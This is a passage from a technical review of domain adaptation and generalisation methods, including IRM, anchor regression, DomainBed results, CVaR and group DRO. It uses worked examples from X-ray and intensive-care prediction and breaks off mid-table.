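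Kaichao You and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but that holds only if features relate to labels in the same way in both domains. Alignment can make that relation differ between domains, even if covariate shift holds for the original images. If the aligned features no longer distinguish day from night, every weight is 1, and the estimated error is 7.2% when the true error is 15.2%. A model that aligns too much can therefore look better than it is.

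*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy builders lose by choosing a model without target labels. The study covered seven transfers between datasets: five between sets of brain scans, for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and two between sets of chest X-rays, for detecting pneumonia. Each transfer used nine of ten algorithms, each trained at three strengths. Saving 50 versions of the model during each run gave 1,350 candidates per transfer.

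Their selection method uses agreement between candidates:

1. Several existing label-free scores, including DEV, each nominate one candidate from every algorithm.
2. The nominated candidates' predicted probabilities are averaged for each target image, and the most probable class becomes a provisional answer.
3. The candidate whose predictions agree best with the provisional answers wins.

The results, in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), were:

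| How the candidate was chosen | Average accuracy | Loss against the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| With target labels | 90.8% | – |
| Xiong and colleagues' method | 84.5% | 6.4 points |
| Agreement with the average of all candidates | 83.0% | 7.8 points |
| Best single score, a variant of DEV | 81.5% | 9.3 points |
| DEV | 80.9% | 10.0 points |
| Lowest source error | 80.7% | 10.1 points |

DEV did barely better than choosing by source error. Agreement helped more. Even the simple version, without nominations, achieved half of the improvement over the best single score. But if most candidates make the same mistake on the target, the provisional answers will contain it too, and the method will favour candidates that repeat it.

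The losses may look somewhat larger than they are because part of the best score among 1,350 candidates will be due to luck, especially on the brain scans, where some datasets contain only a few hundred scans. But small samples don't explain all of the loss. On the two chest X-ray transfers, which have thousands of images each, the best candidates averaged 86.7%, compared with 81.7% for Xiong and colleagues' method and 76.3% for choosing by source error.

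The results don't include a model without adaptation, so they don't show whether a candidate chosen this way beats the original. The search is also slow. On brain scans, each run took about 6 to 15 hours on one graphics processor, so the 27 runs for one transfer would take roughly 160 to 400 hours, before any repeats. Labelling a hundred X-rays for an audit may be cheaper and would also show whether adaptation had helped.

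### Predicting the result before adapting

Builders can save some of this effort by ruling out poor starting points. Diniz and colleagues propose the Potential Adaptability Score (PAS), which compares source datasets and pretrained networks before any adaptation. For each class, it computes the centre of the source images' features. It then measures the distance from each target image to the nearest centre, $d_1$, and to the second nearest, $d_2$, and averages

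$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_2}$$

over the target images. An image at distances 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.2. An image halfway between two classes scores 0, and one exactly at a centre scores 1. A high average means that the network's features already place target images clearly in one class or another.

Across four image benchmarks, PAS had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy after adaptation, compared with 0.37 for MMD between the source and target features. Diniz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to MMD being the same in both directions, even though adapting from an easy domain to a hard one is harder than the reverse. PAS can differ between directions. On Office-Home with ResNet-50, it ranks the two directions correctly for four of the six pairs of domains and picks the best source for all four targets.

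The overall correlation makes the score look more useful than it is, because it includes large differences between benchmarks and networks. Within single benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.76. Builders also cannot convert a score into an accuracy. On the Office-31 benchmark with ResNet-50, a score of 0.265 went with an accuracy of 71.8%, and a score of 0.286 with 90.5%.

PAS is also calculated as if the nearest class were the right one. It did worst on ImageCLEF, where many photographs contain several objects. An image could lie close to the centre of a class that appeared in it but wasn't its label, so it scored highly even though the prediction was wrong. The same could happen with X-rays if a patient has two conditions and the model predicts the one that isn't the label.

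## When the target is unknown but several source domains are available

Suppose a team has labelled X-rays from three hospitals and wants a model that will work at a fourth, which hasn't been chosen yet. The team can train on the pooled data or try domain generalisation.

Either way, they have to assume some connection between the first three hospitals and the next. They might assume that the next hospital is another random draw from the same population of hospitals, which only lets them hope for good results at most hospitals. Or they might assume that some relation between image and diagnosis is the same at every hospital, however much everything else varies. A model that relies on this relation would work even at a very unusual hospital, but they have to find the relation first.

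### What differences between sources can reveal

ColoredMNIST, a standard test made from images of handwritten digits, shows why it can help to keep the sources apart. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong on purpose, so a model that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colours, which matches the label more often in some domains than in others:

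| Accuracy | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Following the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Pooled training produces a model that predicts from colour, because colour gives the right answer for 85% of the combined training data. In the test domain, the same model is wrong 90% of the time. In medical imaging, a scanner's background marks could mislead a model in the same way.

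By keeping the two training domains separate, the builders can see that the colour's reliability varies between them while the shape's does not. They could not see this if the colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both. Several sources therefore help only if they differ in the respect that will matter at the target.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). A feature extractor $\Phi$ turns each input into features, and a classifier $\beta$ makes a prediction from them. With $E$ source domains, the objective as stated by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, is

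$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(\beta\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} R_e(\beta'\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every source domain, given the features.

In ColoredMNIST, a logistic classifier should give the colour a weight of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in the first training domain and $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ in the second. Because these weights differ, features that include the colour violate the constraint. The right weight for the shape is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ in both domains. The constrained problem is difficult to solve exactly, so developers usually add a penalty to the loss for each domain, $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\beta R_e\rVert^2$. The penalty is zero if no small change to the classifier would improve its performance in that domain.

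Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out when invariant risk minimisation (IRM) succeeds. In their model, stable features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while $d$ unstable features have a relation that varies. The input is a linear function of all these features, and there is unlimited data from every source domain. IRM then finds the stable features if there are more than $d$ source domains. With $d$ or fewer, a solution that uses unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training error than one that uses only stable features.

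For example, suppose there are two unstable features and two hospitals, and half the patients have pneumonia. Every feature has a variance of 1, and these are the averages for patients with pneumonia (patients without it have the same averages with the opposite sign):

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First unstable feature | 2 | 1 | −2 |
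| Second unstable feature | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of the unstable features | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Each unstable feature on its own violates the constraint in invariant risk minimisation (IRM), but their sum satisfies it because the sum has the same relation to pneumonia at both training hospitals, A and B. A classifier that uses only the stable feature is wrong about 16% of the time at every hospital. One that also uses the sum is wrong about 1% of the time at the training hospitals, so IRM favours it, but this classifier is wrong about 93% of the time at the new hospital.

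Data from a third hospital could reveal the problem. If both unstable features averaged 1 for its pneumonia patients, their sum would average 2 there, and no other combination of the two would pass either. But an image can have hundreds of unstable features, and most builders have data from far fewer hospitals than that.

Adding more hospitals may not be enough if the input is a non-linear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features on inputs near the training data and behaves like a pooled model on other inputs. With 100 unstable features, this model can differ from the ideal model on fewer than 4 in a million training examples, so its penalty is almost zero. In a domain sufficiently unlike the sources, it does no better than pooled training, and it is nearly always wrong if the unstable relations reverse there.

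This proves that a bad solution can look almost perfect. It doesn't prove that training will find one, but if it did, the builders couldn't tell it from a good one with source data alone. Several variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between domains, have the same weakness. The problem goes away if the sources cover nearly everything that could happen at a target, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training should then work as well.

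### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018) introduced a less demanding method, which lets a model use unstable features but penalises it for making different average errors at different hospitals. Londschien and colleagues illustrate this instability with drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs should have the same effect on blood pressure everywhere, but their association with death depends on treatment policy, because doctors give them to the sickest patients and some hospitals use them more readily than others.

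For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, and with hospitals as the groups, the objective is

$$\min_\beta \sum_{e}\Big[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i - x_i\beta)^2 + (\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\Big]$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples from hospital $e$ and $\bar r_e$ is the average residual there, meaning the average of the true value minus the prediction. If $\gamma = 1$, the penalty disappears and this is pooled training. As $\gamma$ grows, the model has to be closer to right on average at every hospital, even if its predictions for individual patients get worse.

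Suppose two models predict how ill a patient will be the next day, on some numerical scale. Model 1 treats the use of a blood-pressure drug as a strong sign of illness. Hospital A gives the drug readily and Hospital B rarely does, so Model 1 predicts values that are too high at A and too low at B. Model 2 relies on the drug much less. The hospitals have equal numbers of patients:

| | Average residual at A | Average residual at B | Variance of residuals within each hospital | Objective per patient, $\gamma=1$ | Objective per patient, $\gamma=4$ |
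|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Model 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.31 | 1.34 |

Pooled training favours Model 1, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 4$ favours Model 2.

The objective per patient is the variance plus $\gamma\bar r^2$. This is also the mean squared error at a hospital whose average residual is $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those at A and B. Setting $\gamma = 4$ therefore prepares the model for a hospital that differs from the average twice as much as A and B do. In this example, Model 2 is the better choice when $\gamma$ exceeds 1.25, which corresponds to a hospital that differs from the average only about 12% more than A and B do.

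The guarantee covers larger shifts in the directions already present in the training data. Three hospitals give at most two such directions. If the fourth hospital differs in a way the first three do not, no value of $\gamma$ protects against that difference. The penalty also misses differences that don't affect the averages. If a feature with an average of zero raises risk at one hospital and lowers it at another, a model that ignores the difference can still have an average residual of zero at both.

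### How special methods compare with pooled training

By 2020 researchers had proposed many domain generalisation methods and reported that they worked, but their experiments used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented pooled training performed as well as the state of the art across all the datasets. They also argued that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because its builders have no target data to choose them with.

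After this result, researchers no longer gave a new method much credit for beating a poorly tuned baseline. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) cite Teterwak and colleagues' (2025) work on the improved baseline ERM++ as further evidence that well-tuned pooled training can compete with special methods on standard benchmarks.

Some later papers do report gains on DomainBed's datasets. On TerraIncognita, which contains photographs of wild animals from cameras at four locations, *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 47.8% for pooled training and 51.1% for its own method, GMDG, both with the network ResNet-50. Adding a weight-averaging technique called SWAD raises these to 50.0% and 53.0%. With a larger network, GMDG reaches 60.7% without SWAD. That is 9.6 points higher than with ResNet-50, about three times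 the gain from replacing pooled training with GMDG. The table has no result for pooled training with the larger network, so it doesn't show how much GMDG adds there.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of source and target domains, and gave each method the same search for good settings. These are some of the average accuracies with several source domains, including those of two special methods, MOOSA and MBCD:

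| Task | Pooled training | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors, vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment of speakers, video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

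Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently best. MBCD, for instance, came first on the kitchen videos and last on the motor faults.

Their results favour some methods more than this conclusion suggests. They tested ten combinations of dataset and input types with several sources, and MOOSA had a higher average accuracy than pooled training in all ten, by 3.5 points on average. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat pooled training in all ten. Eight of the ten combinations use the same two video datasets, so they aren't independent tests, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck alone.

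It is less clear that comparing domains produced these gains. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and CMRF makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. JAT does compare domains, by training features that make them hard to tell apart. Its average gain was smaller, 1.9 points. Some of the benefit probably comes from better use of video and sound, which wouldn't help builders who have only X-rays.

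Results in intensive care had also been discouraging. According to Londschien and colleagues, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) studied prediction models trained on data from several institutions and found that many domain generalisation methods had little benefit over simple baselines.

### Gains from anchor regression in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues' study is an exception. They compared values of $\gamma$ on the intensive-care databases described earlier, treating each source database as a group. They tested linear anchor regression and a decision-tree version, which has no comparable guarantee.

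For predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the tree version with $\gamma > 1$ cut the mean squared error by around 1% on the collection of American hospitals, the Swiss database, the older Boston database and the Chicago network, and by around 3% on the Chinese children's hospital. The linear version cut the error by 1% to 3% on the Salzburg database, the Chinese patients with suspected infections and the children's hospital. Other targets showed little or no gain.

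Even a 1% reduction can be equivalent to a lot of extra data. The researchers asked how many local patients a model trained only on the target would need to match the external model. For the older Boston database, the tree version with a good $\gamma$ roughly doubled that number. The linear version did the same for the American collection, Salzburg and the patients with suspected infections.

The largest percentage gain came at the children's hospital. The earlier crossing points showed that collecting a little local data there would have helped more than using external data better.

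Builders would also not have obtained these possible gains in practice, because the researchers could see how each value of $\gamma$ performed on the target. Builders have to choose $\gamma$ without that information, for instance by leaving out one source database at a time. This method usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the most distant targets.

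The creatinine data suggest why. The core databases' average log creatinine levels all lie within about 0.08 of their overall average. The children's hospital's average is about 0.58 below it, more than seven times as far. If the model's average residuals shifted in proportion, the builders would need a $\gamma$ of around 50. They can't estimate the shift to children by leaving out one adult database at a time.

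Choosing $\gamma$ from prior knowledge instead is also difficult. In the linear model, when the researchers made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ became about ten times smaller. There is no known explanation for this, so an estimate of how far away the target is doesn't directly give a value for $\gamma$.

### How many source domains are enough

If hospitals are random draws, the builders can ask how many they need. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, studied this under covariate shift. With $E$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, the expected risk of a pooled model exceeds that of the best model of its type by an amount that shrinks in proportion to

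$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mE}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}$$

With 3 hospitals and 10,000 X-rays from each, the second term is 100 times the first, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of X-rays per hospital would barely change the total, but going from 3 hospitals to 12 would halve it.

Gouk and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their proof allows a domain to consist of a single repeated example. More data from that domain then adds nothing, so learning from $E$ domains is as hard as learning from $E$ examples. Data from a real hospital is far more informative. The theorem also leaves room for constant-factor improvements. It assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere, so it is not evidence against methods for cases like ColoredMNIST, where the same coloured digit calls for different predictions in different domains.

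Fewer domains are enough if the builders can make stronger assumptions about them. If the domains are all within a small distance of one another, the extra risk from seeing only a few of them is at most that distance. Data from a single domain can be enough if any input that occurs in one domain can occur in all the others, its frequency differs between domains by at most a fixed factor, and the model can represent the correct rule. In both cases, Gouk and colleagues find that a general method can improve little, if at all, on pooled training.

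*Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022), an earlier version of this work, concludes from the theory that builders should restrict a model's complexity more for use at new hospitals than for use at the source hospitals, because the model can overfit to those hospitals as well as to individual patients. The researchers tested this using linear models on pretrained features, where complexity is easy to control, and found that the best settings for new domains were more restrictive.

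A model with low average risk can still fail at some hospitals, as in the first section's comparison of two models. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) therefore look for a model whose error stays below some limit at nearly every new hospital. They choose the model with the lowest worst-case error across the sources.

A simple calculation shows why this takes many hospitals. A model that fails at 30% of all hospitals has a $0.7^3$, or 34%, chance of doing well at three random ones. Suppose the builders compare ten models and want to be 95% sure that none of those that pass at every source fails at more than 10% of hospitals. It is enough to have

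$$10 \times 0.9^{E} \le 0.05$$

which requires 51 hospitals.

Builders usually choose from infinitely many possible models, so Dwork, Hu and Shao replace the number of models with a measure they call the domain shattering dimension. Take a set of hospitals and divide it into two groups in any way. If, for every such division, some model does well throughout one group and fails throughout the other, the models "shatter" the set. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set they can shatter. If some model does well everywhere, the share of new hospitals at which the chosen model fails is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

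$$\frac{D\log^2 E + \log(1/\delta)}{E}$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that the number of hospitals has to grow roughly in proportion to $D$. $D$ is small if the hospitals are similar or the models are simple. It is never much larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of a model's complexity, so anything learnable from one domain is also learnable across domains, given enough domains. But the builders can't measure $D$ from three hospitals, so the theory doesn't give them a target number of hospitals.

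Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, blame the disappointing results on DomainBed on this shortage, since its datasets have only three to six domains each. They prove that in some cases even unlimited data from each domain can't make up for having too few domains. To test the effect, they created up to 192 versions of ColoredMNIST, each with a different match between colour and label, and tested on a domain where the colour was useless:

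| Source domains | Pooled training | IRM | MLDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.6% |

MLDG, which simulates the move to a new domain during training, did slightly better than pooled training. Increasing the number of domains from 4 to 10 helped far more than changing the method. IRM was consistently worse than pooled training, but all the methods used default settings, and better tuning might have helped it.

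This was an easy test for pooled training. The researchers drew how often colour matched the label evenly from 0% to 100%, so colour was useless on average over many domains, as it was in the test domain. With 192 domains, pooled training came close to the 75% accuracy that a perfect reader of shapes would achieve. The experiment doesn't show what happens if colour is misleading in the same direction at nearly every source and then reverses at the target. Wang and colleagues report that even the best algorithm did no better than guessing in DomainBed's original version of that test.

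### If an adversary picks the target

The next hospital to use the model may not be a random draw from the same population as the source hospitals. Hospitals that supply data tend to be large and well funded, while those that most need an outside model may be small and remote. A cautious approach is to assume that an adversary who knows the model picks the target on which it performs worst.

The outcome depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* proves that pooled training, possibly with some added noise, has the best worst-case performance of any method when the adversary can only change the weights of known subgroups.

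Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu let the adversary choose any target, so no method can guarantee a low error. They rule out every model whose error at any source hospital is above a chosen limit, then aim for a model that does about as well on the target as the worst of those that remain. They can't guarantee anything better, because the source data give no reason to prefer one remaining model over another.

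In ColoredMNIST, suppose a rule is acceptable if its error is at most 30% in every training domain. Classifying by shape gives an error of 25% in both training domains, and classifying by colour gives 10% and 20%, so both rules are acceptable. But the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, so a low error in training does not guarantee a low error there. Adding a training domain in which colour matches the label half the time would rule out the colour rule, because its error there would be 50%. For the same reason, data from one unusual hospital can be more useful than data from many typical ones.

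In the worst case, the number of labelled examples needed to check every model against every source grows in proportion to the number of sources, $k$. If the builders also accept models that fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the sources (unrelated to the $\gamma$ of anchor regression), the number depends on $1/\gamma$ instead. With 1,000 source hospitals and a tolerance of 1%, this cuts the requirement roughly tenfold, because the builders can test a random selection of the hospitals and don't need data from all of them. This reduces only the number of labelled examples. If the target is a random draw after all, the number of hospitals they need still depends on the domain shattering dimension. The larger set of surviving models also weakens the guarantee, and builders with three hospitals can't use this relaxation, because ignoring even one would mean ignoring a third of their evidence.

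Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also find that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the target doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed unless it is large enough to train a model by itself. In the intensive-care results, however, there was a range in which refitting an external model with some target patients worked best. Both findings can hold because the theorem concerns the hardest cases an adversary could construct, and real hospitals are usually more alike than the domains in those cases.

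### When special methods have beaten pooled training

In intensive care data, anchor regression improved performance most when the target differed from the sources more than the sources differed from one another. Its theory assumes that the target shifts in the same directions as the sources, only further. The method therefore has little to correct when a new hospital resembles the source hospitals, and the sources give it no information about an entirely new kind of difference.

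The builders don't have to group their data by hospital. Londschien and colleagues also grouped patients by ward, type of admission, insurance, year and diagnosis codes, and still found gains on some targets. The diagnosis codes worked even though doctors usually assign them at the end of a stay, which violates one of the method's assumptions. Builders with only three hospitals could therefore use differences within each hospital, such as those between scanners, if they expect the next hospital to differ in similar ways.

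Builders may also know something about how the domains differ that the data don't show. Gouk and colleagues point out that if domains differ only by a known kind of change, such as rotation, builders can choose a type of model whose errors are nearly unaffected by it. This can greatly reduce the number of source domains needed. Every model they consider must have this property, because choosing models that seem unaffected in the source data doesn't give the same guarantee. For X-rays, the builders might know that scanners differ in brightness but not whether that is the only difference.

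For builders with data from three hospitals and no such knowledge, pooled training with a good pretrained network is the sensible starting point. They can also try anchor regression or another special method, provided they tune pooled training just as carefully. If they have money left over, data from a fourth and fifth hospital, chosen to be unlike the first three, will probably help more than a different training objective.

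## When one robust model is the better choice

A hospital group may want to run the same pneumonia model at all its sites, including some that can't supply data in advance. The builders then can't adapt the model to each site, and if all their X-rays come from one hospital, they can't compare sources either. They can still train a single robust model, either by defining an ambiguity set and minimising the worst risk over it, or by training on data so varied that most deployment data will resemble some of it.

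If the same classifier is best in every domain, a flexible model can do well in all of them, and making it robust lowers its performance only slightly. Otherwise, improving results on hard cases usually worsens them on easy ones, so the builders have to decide how much robustness they need.

### How large the set should be

Suppose 90% of X-rays are clear and 10% are faint, and the builders have two finished models. Every clear X-ray has the same loss, and so does every faint one:

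| | Clear | Faint | Average | Worst 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.225 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.125 |

Model A is better on average, but the builders may want a low loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of cases. The worst such subpopulation contains all the faint X-rays and an equal number of clear ones, and Model B is much better on it.

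If a share $h$ of the X-rays is faint, the losses are $0.05 + 0.35h$ for A and $0.10 + 0.05h$ for B. They are equal at $h = 1/6$, which is the share of faint X-rays in a subpopulation that contains 60% of all cases. B is therefore the better choice if the builders need to protect smaller subpopulations, and A is better if they don't.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure, the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is also a worst-case risk over an ambiguity set, which contains every reweighting of the data in which no case counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. Choosing $\alpha$ = 20% therefore means claiming that faint X-rays may rise from 10% of the total to 50% at some hospital where the model is deployed.

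The builders can check that claim by asking hospitals how many of their X-rays are faint. If no hospital reports more than 15%, Model A is better at every one. At 15% its loss is 0.1025, against 0.1075 for B, so choosing B to be safe would increase the loss to provide protection that no hospital needs. But if one site takes most of its X-rays at the bedside and 40% are faint, A's loss there is 0.19 and B's is 0.12.

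The claim is harder to see if the set is a ball around the training distribution, because its size is then an abstract number. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give a useful formula for the case where only the mix of known groups can change. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in training, and let $w_g$ be how many times as common it becomes. If the set contains every mix with $\sum_g p_g (w_g-1)^2 \le \delta$, and $\delta$ is not too large, the worst-case risk is

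$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g (R_g - R)^2}$$

where $R_g$ is the risk on group $g$ and $R$ is the average risk. The second square root is the standard deviation of the risk across groups, which is 0.105 for Model A and 0.015 for Model B. The order of the two models changes at $\delta \approx 0.05$. Few builders could say whether 0.05 is a large shift, but it is the value at which one X-ray in six is faint. Translating the radius into a quantity of this kind lets them judge whether it is realistic.

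### When worst-case training picks the same classifier

In the example, all faint X-rays had the same loss. Suppose instead that the numbers are error rates, so that each answer is either right or wrong. Model A is wrong on 8.5% of all X-rays and Model B on 10.5%. The worst 20% of cases for A now consists of all its errors plus some X-rays it gets right, so its error rate there is 8.5/20, or 42.5%, compared with 52.5% for B. Model A is now better on the worst 20% of cases, and no other value of $\alpha$ makes B better.

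The reason is that CVaR with a right-or-wrong loss depends only on the average error rate:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\alpha}\right)$$

Hu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for a large family of balls around the training distribution. Unless the worst-case error reaches 100%, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by average error. The balls are flexible enough to include distributions made up mainly of a model's mistakes, so its worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes it makes.

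Models usually train on smoother losses, but this doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that, for two-class problems, a solution of worst-case training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as X-rays labelled with the wrong diagnosis, without making its classifications more robust.

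Their remedy is to limit the set to mixes of groups that the builders specify. They tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. These are three of the results:

| Dataset | Error measured on | Ordinary training | Worst case over a ball | Worst case over class mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Original mix | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| | Worst class mix | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
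| Letter | Original mix | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| | Worst class mix | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satimage | Original mix | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| | Worst class mix | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Training on class mixes lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and raised the average error on seven. On Satimage it raised the average error by 7 points without lowering the worst-case error. The test used the same set of mixes as the training, so the results show how the method performs when the builders have guessed the set correctly.

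Zhai and colleagues respond to the criticism differently, by keeping the flexible set and randomising the classifier. If five models are each right 90% of the time, and at most one of them is wrong on any given X-ray, then picking a model at random for each patient keeps the chance of an error at or below 20%, even on the worst tenth of cases. A single model with the same average accuracy is wrong on every case in its worst tenth.

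I would not rely on this for a diagnostic tool.

In this example, a majority vote of the five models would be right every time, so choosing one at random loses accuracy. It could also give two patients with identical X-rays different diagnoses. In general, though, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average accuracy.

### Guarding against named groups

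Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also restricts the set to mixes of known groups, but allows any mix at all. An average over groups can't exceed the risk of the worst one, so the objective is

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

In the first example, Model B is the better choice by worst-group loss, at 0.15 against 0.40. Choosing it is cautious because it means planning for a hospital where every X-ray is faint.

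During training, the algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that group's current loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. Groups on which the model does badly therefore count for more and more until it improves on them.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions. Each combination of label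 and irrelevant feature is a group. The accuracies on the worst group were:

| | Ordinary, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in all groups, leaving no real differences to rebalance. Stopping training early, or penalising large parameters much more strongly than usual, prevented this fit, so the losses still differed between groups and group DRO could rebalance them.

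Comparing group DRO with ordinary training when both use early stopping exaggerates the benefit, because stopping early made ordinary training worse on two of the three tasks. Compared with the better ordinary model on each task, with or without early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points.

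*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for the failures by proving that, for linear models with more parameters than examples and for very wide neural networks, any method that reweights training examples ends up with nearly the same model as ordinary training. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result with group DRO as an example.

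In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero changes the coefficients only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits every example perfectly. Reweighting the examples changes the path that training takes, but if training continues until the fit is perfect, it reaches the same combination. The weights affect the final model only if the builders stop training earlier or penalise the coefficients.

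A model can also fit a small group well in training and still fail on new examples from that group. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and the builders choose $C$. A group with 56 examples gets five times the adjustment of a group with 1,400.

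Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it can only protect groups that are in the training data. For X-rays, the builders could group images by scanner or by the patient's position, which hospitals often record. They could not include a scanner that none of their sources owns.

### Using target inputs to narrow the set

If a hospital sends unlabelled X-rays, the builders can rule out many distributions that a wide set would include. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with two balls. The first is centred on the source distribution. The second is centred on a distribution that combines the target's inputs with the source's labelling, $P_T(x)\,P_S(y\mid x)$. The set contains only distributions that lie in both:

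$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q\,\|\,P_S) \le \rho_S \ \text{ and } \ D(Q\,\|\,P_T(x)P_S(y\mid x)) \le \rho_T\}$$

Here $D$ is a divergence, and $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the radii. Under covariate shift, the target would be at the centre of the second ball. A positive $\rho_T$ also allows for some difference in labelling.

The second ball can make the worst case much less pessimistic. In the paper's simulation, where losses lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case risk is provably at most 0.08 above the true target risk. The same kind of calculation with the source ball alone gives a bound of 0.30.

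In its simplest form, the method trains on source examples with weights $w(x)^\tau$, where $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ is the usual weight for covariate shift and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. Take the street camera from the section on unlabelled data, with 20% night scenes in the source and 70% in the target:

| $\tau$ | Day weight | Night weight | Night share of total weight | Value of 1,000 images |
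|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1,000 |
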